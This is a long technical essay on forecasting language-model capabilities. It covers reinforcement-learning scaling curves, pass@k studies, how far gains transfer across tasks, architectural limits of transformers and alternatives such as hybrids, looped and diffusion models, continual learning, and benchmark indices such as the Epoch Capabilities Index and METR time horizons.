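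Early scores can be misleading about which method is better. Runs with small batches or short reasoning led at first but fell behind later. By fitting a curve to the scores so far, a developer can often spot this before paying for the full run. Outsiders do not have the curve, and they would have no reason to expect a numerical correction to add nine points.

The forecasts also extrapolate much less far than forecasts for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, while Khatri and colleagues extended their curves to two or three times the computation used to fit them. Each curve holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a developer must start training a new model before fitting its curve. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that links reinforcement learning to model size, pretraining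 computation and training data.

Their method also does not predict scores on other kinds of task. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose along with scores on these problems, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the 1,000 problems kept rising. When the team trained a model on mathematics and code together, each subject followed its own smooth curve, but this did not test a subject left out of training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to several kinds of task. How well these predicted later performance varied with the training data and the subject tested.

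### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. If it only improves reliability, forecasters can find out in advance which tasks it could improve by having the pretrained model try each task many times and seeing which ones it ever completes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Results for code and for problems with images were similar. On the Minerva benchmark,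 a model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

A model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score has risen from 16% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the problems, whereas before training it would almost certainly have solved both within 256 attempts.

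A model may reach a correct answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them, at least one of its attempts contained correct reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

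*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues with a smaller test. The test used 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Short training mostly taught the model to set out its answers properly, though longer training also brought a modest gain in reasoning.

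Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer in *ProRL* and came to the opposite conclusion. They report that their trained model found strategies that the original never produced, even with extensive sampling. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and a mix of reasoning tasks. A follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports improvements in mathematics, programming and logic, but often no meaningful progress on harder categories such as games. One would expect this if the model almost never succeeded at those tasks before training.

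Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model is able to solve on some tasks and expand it on others. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. On most mathematics benchmarks, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on a set of programming contest problems.

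They explain both results by supposing that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Training changes how often the model picks each strategy. If only one strategy works and the model picks it once in 10,000 attempts, the model has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy ten times as common, the chance rises to 64%, and the model seems to have gained an ability. If training favours other strategies instead, the model may lose an ability.

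Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies a model used before and after training, in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model would never have used those strategies.

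On this explanation, whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. Testing the pretrained model many times on a task still helps predict what training could improve, but it can miss a good deal. A forecaster who had ruled out every BoxNet problem that Qwen failed 1,024 times would have been wrong about at least a sixth of the problems. Outsiders usually cannot run this test on closed models, because developers seldom give access to the pretrained model.

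Developers can also choose how much success over many attempts to give up for success on the first. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) point out in *Compute Aligned Training* that standard methods keep making a model more confident on problems it would already solve within a few attempts. They changed the objective to favour success within 64 attempts and used it to train a small model to imitate correct answers to mathematics problems. The model solved 67.6% of problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), compared with 59.8% under the standard objective. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) was 13.5% instead of 15.8%, a difference not much larger than the statistical error. A developer might prefer the new objective for proofs, because a proof checker can pick out an attempt that works. It would be a poor choice for reading charts if the user cannot tell which of 64 readings is right.

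### How far gains spread

Nobody can write training tasks for everything people use a model for, so much of what a model can do depends on how training affects tasks outside the training set. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics problems always improved performance in mathematics. On many other tasks, the same training made one of the two models, Qwen and Gemma, better and the other worse. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding, but not its performance on every other task.

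Their explanation in terms of strategies also applies here. Training makes a strategy more common if it worked on similar training problems. A new task benefits if the same strategy works there. If the task needs a strategy that training never rewarded, the favoured strategies displace it and the model gets worse at the task. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses artificial problems designed to reveal which strategy a model follows, and it also uses strategies to explain which gains carry over to harder, unfamiliar subjects. A forecast based on this explanation would require knowing which strategies each task needs, which ones the model already prefers, and which tasks it treats as similar. Cheng and colleagues' theory fits the broad pattern of their results, but it relies on simplifying assumptions about the network and does not predict particular scores.

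Other studies conflict even on whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained separate models on mathematics, code, general questions and database queries, then tested each on the other three subjects. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects, including code, by up to 25.9 points (on general questions), while training on database queries made mathematics worse by four points. These figures are statistical bounds on performance, not raw scores. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made coding 3.23% worse, and training on code made mathematics 3.31% worse.

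Gains seem to spread more dependably among tasks that involve similar work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 coding-agent tasks. Experts wrote the tasks and, for many of them, hidden checks on the result. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. One was SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take several hours, far longer than any in the training set. The model also had to use a harness it had not trained with. It completed five of the 20 tasks, up from one, so its 20-point gain comes from four tasks. The six benchmarks cover different domains, but all of them test an agent working at a computer, so the results provide little evidence about whether such training would help a model read a chart or give legal advice.

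The type of reward can matter as much as the subject of the training tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the two separately, using small Qwen and Llama models. Some models trained on ordinary chat requests, with their answers scored by a reward model (a second model that estimates how good an answer is). They improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics with an automatic checker. Models improved at open-ended requests only with a reward model, and the gains grew as the training requests became more open-ended. With a checker, performance on open-ended requests soon levelled off, whatever the training requests were. The experiments covered only single answers without long reasoning, so the pattern might differ for agents or reasoning models.

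### Training tasks that outsiders cannot see

In all these experiments the researchers knew which tasks they had trained on, but people forecasting commercial models usually don't, because companies build training tasks themselves or buy them from suppliers and rarely publish them. The coding experiment with Kimi shows that a small number of tasks can matter. A company could commission another 1,700 tasks without outsiders noticing, and its next model might do considerably better at the kind of work they cover.

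In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Andrej Karpathy (2026), who co-founded OpenAI, attributes much of the unevenness in models' abilities to such decisions. He says that models do best where results are easy to verify and "labs care" about the subject. He thinks developers have left out many tasks that a program could check because the ability would have little commercial value. Like Dubois, he thinks staffing plays a part. In a post that Willison quotes, he says the largest part of the team works on domains such as coding because businesses pay for the results.

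A summary of the talk, which Karpathy had a language model write, turns this into a rough formula that multiplies how verifiable a task is by the attention developers give it in training, the amount of relevant data and its economic value. Forecasters can judge verifiability and economic value from outside, but because the factors are multiplied, a low value for either of the other two is enough to keep the result low. The next model may therefore still be bad at a task that is easy to check and worth money.

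Developers also respond to embarrassing failures. Models became well known for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and Karpathy noted that developers had since patched this. He said leading models might still advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. If a later model gets that question right, a forecaster cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model reasons better about everyday situations or was trained on similar questions.

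Karpathy's clearest example is chess, although it concerns pretraining data. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data, which made the model improve much more than it otherwise would have, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. He concludes that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what companies put into the training mix.

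OpenAI has confirmed part of this. An appendix to its *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated at least 1800, well above a typical club player. The appendix does not give the number of games or compare the data with GPT-3.5's, so it does not prove that these games caused the improvement. Willison (2024) pointed to indirect evidence in November, when no other company's language models had yet shown any talent for chess. If general ability had been enough, some of them would probably have played well too.

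The appendix appeared in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. In the meantime, a forecaster who attributed GPT-4's chess ability to general progress would have expected similar gains in other games and in competitors' models. Knowing about the training data would have limited that expectation to cases where a company had made the same choice about its data.

### Tasks that are hard to check

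The largest uncertainty is about work that no program can mark right or wrong, such as much of law, medicine and writing. In an interview from around March 2026, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, the interviewer told Jakub Pachocki it was not clear that reinforcement learning had produced true generalisation. Companies seemed able to improve a model at whatever they chose to work on, but only one thing at a time. The interviewer added that in law or medicine it may be harder to run thousands of attempts and tell which ones succeeded. If this sceptical view is right, progress will depend on how many subjects companies can afford to prepare tasks for, and forecasters will have to assess each subject separately.

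Pachocki expected improvements like those in mathematics and code to reach fields where work has no clear right answer. He argued that tasks that are hard to judge have much in common with tasks that take a long time. A mathematician with a year to solve a well-defined problem will know at the end whether she has succeeded, but it is unclear what she should do on the first day. A model that learns to judge its partial progress on long problems would be learning much of what it needs for hard-to-judge tasks. Pachocki also thought that pretraining alone gives models some sense of what good unfinished work looks like, so they would manage longer tasks even without much more reinforcement learning.

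He reported "very encouraging signs" that OpenAI could scale up reinforcement learning in more general domains, but gave no figures. He has seen unpublished results, but also has a stake in the method's success. *Where and What to Reward?* found that models improve at open-ended requests when a reward model scores their answers. This gives his claim some support, though only for short answers from small models.

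Pachocki said that mathematics had long been OpenAI's "North Star" because results are easy to measure and problems can be arbitrarily hard. By the time of the interview, the company was shifting its focus to how useful its next models would be in the real world. This statement gives forecasters a rare public clue to which tasks a company will train on, but it is too general to show whether reading charts is among them.

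Karpathy also expects hard-to-check work to become trainable. He suggested that even writing could have a reward if several models acted as judges. But even in programming, where rewards work best, he finds that models often write code that runs but is bloated, repetitive and fragile. When he asked them to keep simplifying a small program, they couldn't. He suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one. A model trained only on whether tests pass could therefore become very good at fixing bugs and still leave programs harder to maintain.

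## Theory and experiments on how architecture shapes what a model can do

Training can teach a network only what its architecture allows it to compute. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, the model uses a step called attention to combine information from earlier positions in the text, then updates the numbers that represent each position. It does this for all positions at once, so developers can train transformers quickly on modern chips. But information can go through only as many processing steps as there are layers, however long the text is.

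### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In a shell game with five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time and a player has to say where the ball ends up. The player can update the ball's position after each swap, so a longer game takes more updates. But a transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers for ten thousand swaps as for ten. Following a variable through a long program to find a bug can pose the same problem.

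*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Each of these problems can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. If widely believed conjectures about computation are true, the class excludes the shell game, solving systems of linear equations, and checking whether a route links two points in a network of one-way streets. More training cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every possible setting of the parameters. However, the limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a transformer with enough layers can still handle short games.

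Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model reads its own output. If it is tracking a ball through a series of swaps and writes down where the ball is after each one, each pass has to handle only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much what a model can do depends on the number of steps it writes for an input of *n* tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
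| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not the street network |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the shell game |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of *n* = 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10 steps and *n*² is a million. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine, so it can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. These proofs use slightly idealised transformers and show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

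He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied what a trained model loses if its written reasoning is deleted before it answers. They proved that, however the model was trained, its accuracy then cannot exceed that of the best fixed-depth circuit. They tested this on a puzzle much like the shell game, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved every length tested, up to 128 moves, but fell to chance when that writing was erased. With their reasoning deleted, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on AIME and another set of mathematics problems. Nobody knows the theoretical ceiling for such problems, and part of the drop may come from asking the models to answer in a way they had not practised.

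The proofs about a single pass are correct, but they don't cover a model that reasons at length, which runs thousands of passes. A forecaster who overlooked this in 2023 could have concluded that language models would never carry out long chains of reasoning, a year before OpenAI released o1. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, listed "finite computational depth" among the limits that sceptics might believe in, and noted that written reasoning had already partly overcome it. A forecaster who relies on a proved limit therefore has to check that the proof covers the whole system, including written reasoning and tools.

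The theory can still help predict a model's strengths and weaknesses. Models should do better on tasks with many dependent steps when developers let them write more, and worse when developers cut their reasoning to save money. The theory helps much less in predicting which tasks a model will learn out of those its architecture allows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models facts, for example that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then had them complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. A transformer can do the two lookups this requires in one pass. Yet with three years to choose from, transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about half the time. When 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts, the models did little better than guessing.

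### Models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer stores numbers for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Some alternatives keep a memory of fixed size and update it as they read. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer needs 512 mebibytes and a fixed-memory layer needs about one.

However, a memory of fixed size cannot hold arbitrarily long texts. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that this limits copying. A random string of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *D* contains *L* × log₂*D* bits of information, and a model whose memory is more than one bit smaller than that will copy most such strings incorrectly. A memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A small transformer can copy much longer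 strings by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original and writing the token that comes next.

In practice, fixed-memory models had trouble recalling information well before their memory was full. Jelassi and colleagues gave existing models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a fixed-memory model, Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models generally had slightly lower pretraining loss than transformers of the same size, so a forecast based on loss would have favoured Mamba. The order of the material also mattered. In a similar test on small models, the researchers gave the item to look up before the text. The fixed-memory models could then ignore everything but the match, and they did better than most of the transformers.

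Newer fixed-memory models are still poor at retrieving information from their input. Allen-Zhu trained fixed-memory models that matched or beat transformers of the same size on standard benchmarks, which largely test facts stored in the parameters. But none of these fixed-memory models could reliably retrieve a birth year from a text of 500 tokens.

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two designs, and several developers have done so. Merrill and colleagues compared such a hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters. To build the hybrid, they replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with a fixed-memory design called Gated DeltaNet and kept most of the training recipe. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in such hybrids, the attention layers look up information and the fixed-memory layers help determine what to look up.

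Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid can follow a long series of swaps among variables and then fetch the list item that one variable points to, which neither pure design can do. Small hybrids trained on this task stayed almost perfect as it got longer, while both pure designs got worse. Running a program involves such steps, so one might have expected the full-size hybrid to gain most in programming. The table gives scores for the two full-size models, in percent.

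| Stage of training and test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Pretraining: science and technology questions | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Training on long texts: tasks with 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Imitating long reasoning: MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Imitating long reasoning: AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 |

The hybrid was worse than the transformer at code at first, but slightly better after mid-training. Its clearest gains were in knowledge and long texts, although about half of the gain at 64,000 tokens came from a different way of adapting the model to long texts. After learning to imitate long reasoning, the hybrid was worse than the transformer at competition mathematics. Merrill and colleagues think post-training data better suited to the hybrid could improve this, and they found that the results were sensitive to software settings. A forecaster would therefore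 have needed to know how well the developer had adapted its other methods to the new architecture.

Their explanation for the gains in knowledge is that a network uses parameters and training examples on rough approximations of tasks it cannot represent exactly. A more powerful design needs fewer approximations, which leaves more parameters and examples for other things. But in their own experiments, a version of Gated DeltaNet that should be less powerful in theory improved with scale about equally well, which fits this explanation poorly.

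Hybrids are already in use, at least among open models. Merrill and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H.

### Looped models

A looped model runs text through the same layers several times, which adds processing steps without adding parameters. Since models store facts in their parameters, looping should help more with reasoning than with knowledge. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured how many facts models had memorised and found about two bits per parameter, whether the model ran its layers once or four times. The looped models did better on a test of manipulating knowledge.

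*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar split in ordinary language models. It compared a model with 24 different layers to one that ran 12 layers twice, after the same 250 billion tokens of training. According to *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), the looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 for the other model, but its perplexity was 7.90, compared with 7.40. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the looped model's loss was about 0.065 higher. Someone who forecast the mathematics scores from loss would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) describes this as a consistent pattern when models use equal training computation, with looped models doing worse on loss and stored knowledge but matching or beating the others on reasoning.

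The benefit levels off as the number of passes grows. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, treat looping as if it added parameters:

effective parameters = N + κ₁ · N_loop · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N is the actual number of parameters, N_loop is the number in the repeated layers, and R is the number of passes. κ₁ sets the largest possible gain, and κ₂ sets how quickly the model approaches it. If κ₂ were 2, a model would get 39% of the possible gain after two passes, 78% after four and 97% after eight. Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a power law, which has no upper limit. As with reinforcement learning, the forecast depended on choosing a curve with an upper limit.

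Chen and colleagues also combined looping with a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few for each token. With equal training computation, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks, but it needed extra computation for each answer.

The best-known looped models, Huginn and Ouro, have at most about 3 billion parameters. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites a result in which the advantage of a looped mixture-of-experts model grew with scale. That result came from proprietary data and architecture, so at least one company has taken the idea seriously. Developers may also be able to convert existing models instead of training looped ones from scratch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converted a Qwen model with 1.7 billion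 parameters into a looped one, which did better in mathematics and on MMLU-Pro than the original model given further training on the same data.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks or random tokens and fills in or revises many positions in each pass. This can be much faster. The model can also use the text on both sides of a gap, which should help with tasks such as replacing a line in the middle of a program.

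Diffusion models are probably weak at reasoning in which each step depends on the last. A proof by He and colleagues covers any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times. If a diffusion model always takes 20 passes, it can follow the shell game only up to some length, just as a single pass can. It could take more passes for longer problems, but would lose some of its speed. The same limit applies to a looped model that always makes four passes, since its depth does not grow with the problem either.

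A forecaster can use this result to identify which tasks to watch if a developer switches to diffusion, but not to predict how many points the model would lose on a particular benchmark, because the proof concerns inputs of growing length and most benchmark problems are short.

### Why small experiments can rank architectures wrongly

Developers usually try a new design on small models first. This works well if the design saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but with some designs the proportion changes with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one when training takes 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

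Suppose another design is 1.5 times as efficient at every scale. A developer that compares it with the mixture-of-experts model at 10²⁰ operations will prefer it. If the mixture-of-experts advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computation, the mixture-of-experts model becomes the more efficient of the two at about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁵, the design the developer chose needs about 2.7 times as much computation as the mixture-of-experts model for the same result.

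Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of fixed-memory network, grew with scale. In tests on models with at most 29 million parameters, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate to a factor of about 77 at the amounts of training computation used in 2017 and more than 300 at those used in 2023. Most later changes to the transformer, such as new ways to represent word order, reduced the computation needed by about the same proportion at every scale they tested.

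The larger figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from tiny models across several powers of ten, and because better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models but took a constant factor of 2 for them from earlier work, so their study supports Davidson's general point but not his example.

In early 2025, Epoch AI added algorithmic progress to growth in computation, treating the two as separate. Forecasters cannot do this if much algorithmic progress is scale-dependent, because slower growth in computation would also slow the gains from algorithms. Davidson thinks the distortion is small over short periods, because companies probably compare new methods with old ones every few months. In another of his invented examples, a year's new algorithms give about a 3-fold gain at the new model's level of training computation and a 2.5-fold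 gain at the previous model's level, which was a third as large.

Merrill and colleagues did find a change in ranking in their smaller experiments, when they compared a transformer with a hybrid that used Mamba2, a newer version of Mamba, instead of Gated DeltaNet. The table shows the average loss on mathematics, code and general questions, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Nominal parameters | Transformer | Mamba2 hybrid |
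|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.130 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.828 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.698 |

The Mamba2 hybrid beat the transformer at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters, then fell behind at a billion. This is weak evidence of a lasting reversal, because the ranking changed only at the largest size and models with the same nominal size had different actual parameter counts. Still, a developer that stopped at 760 million would have seen no sign of the change. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer at every size.

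Small experiments can also fail to show a difference between architectures. Allen-Zhu studied Canon layers, which let each position mix in information directly from the three tokens before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, most architectures scored about the same after careful tuning, and the benefit of Canon layers was hard to see. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a transformer with Canon layers matched an ordinary transformer's best MMLU score after training on about 30% fewer tokens.

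Gated DeltaNet did better than a simpler fixed-memory design at every size, but adding Canon layers to both made them nearly equal. Allen-Zhu concludes that the more complicated design may have helped mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens. A forecaster who applies a published advantage to a model with different components could therefore count the same gain twice.

Much smaller experiments had predicted most of these differences. Allen-Zhu had trained models with under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that each isolate a skill, such as combining several facts. Those runs cost between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as the large ones, which cost about $100,000 each at 8 billion parameters. This suggests that using small models hinders forecasting less than using broad benchmarks, which can hide a difference in one skill. Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and the layers that did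 well on them, so the method still needs testing on other people's architectures.

### Learning after deployment

All these models stop learning when the developer finishes training them. A user can correct a model during a conversation, and a harness can save notes for the next conversation, but neither changes the parameters. A Gated DeltaNet layer corrects its memory as it processes a text, but that memory starts empty with each new text.

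Advocates of continual learning want models to keep learning on the job after deployment and to retain what they learn, as a new employee does. They expect the largest gains in jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. After six months of work on a program, a model might know why a strange line of code is there and which change would break something else. It might also learn, from being corrected, that one company's charts use an unusual scale.

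Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps updating its parameters, is the least tested of the changes in architecture and training that forecasters have to consider. Merrill, Allen-Zhu and the other researchers measured models with fixed parameters, so their results do not show how much a deployed model could learn or which skills it might lose. Networks often get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Better performance after months on a job would not prove that continual learning works, because saved notes could produce the same improvement. A convincing test would compare a model that updates its parameters with a copy that only keeps notes, and would check both for forgetting on unrelated tasks.

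If such learning worked, a model's scores at release would describe only its starting point. Two customers could start with the same model and have quite different ones a year later. Forecasting what either model could do would require knowing what work it had done and what corrections it had received, as well as how the developer had trained it.

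## Trends across public models: steady overall, with breaks when methods change

Outsiders seldom know which tasks a company trained its model on or what architecture it chose, but they know when it released the model, and they can test it. They can plot the results against release dates and extend the trend without knowing what causes it. This has worked fairly well for overall ability, although the trends became steeper when developers changed how they train models.

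### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the problem of saturated benchmarks by combining about 50 of them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its formula:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). α_b sets how steeply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. If α_b is 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 88% when its ability is two units higher, and 27% when its ability is one unit lower.

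Epoch AI starts with only the scores and uses a program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. This method can compare two models that haven't been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 27% and model B 50% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 27% and model C 50% on a harder one. If both slopes are 1, B is one unit above A and C is one unit above B, so C is two units above A. Epoch AI needs these indirect comparisons because most of the roughly 200 models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

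The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale so that it scored 150. A model that scores 150 is therefore not "50% better" than one that scores 100.

### Why one number works, and what it leaves out

One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a principal-component analysis by Ruan and colleagues, in which a single weighted combination of benchmark scores accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores between models. Lewis thinks a common scale works because language models are similar, much as human brains are. If so, the scale may work less well once developers adopt architectures with different strengths, such as looped or diffusion models.

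Suppose a model's ECI implies that it should score 50% on a programming benchmark and 50% on a chart-reading benchmark, but it actually scores 70% and 30%. The differences between the actual and implied scores are called residuals. They reflect the model's capability profile, mixed with random variation, the effects of the harness, and any training aimed at that type of test. A model with the two scores reversed could have the same ECI, so a forecast of ECI does not predict the residuals.

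The 80% figure understates how much the residuals matter to a forecaster, because it comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. Suppose scores have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from overall ability and 20 from everything else. Models released within a few months of one another differ much less in overall ability, so among them the 80 might shrink to 8 while the 20 stays the same. Overall ability would then account for only 29% of the variance. Pimpale and colleagues also cite David Owen, who could predict models' combined score on BIG-Bench but not their scores on individual tasks.

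### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR applies the same kind of curve to single tasks, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person:

chance of success = σ(α × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the time the person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Together these imply that α is about 0.8, which lets us calculate the chance of success on tasks of other lengths.

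| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 87% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 23 hours | 13% |

A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails at many shorter tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones. The formula also gives all tasks of the same length the same chance of success. But a model might always succeed at half of the two-hour tasks and always fail at the other half, and nobody could tell from its time horizon which tasks it would fail.

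The human times depend on who does the tasks. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average but are new to the project. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best thought of as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Lewis notes that METR's engineers, who knew the codebase, did tasks from it about ten times as fast as outside testers.

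Doubling the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were not much harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons will appear to grow unusually fast while models pass through the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

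### When the trends became steeper

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions mainly over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

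Progress had accelerated in every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen gradually also did well, so it is hard to tell a single break from continuous acceleration. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used the two-line method, because there were no reasoning models yet.

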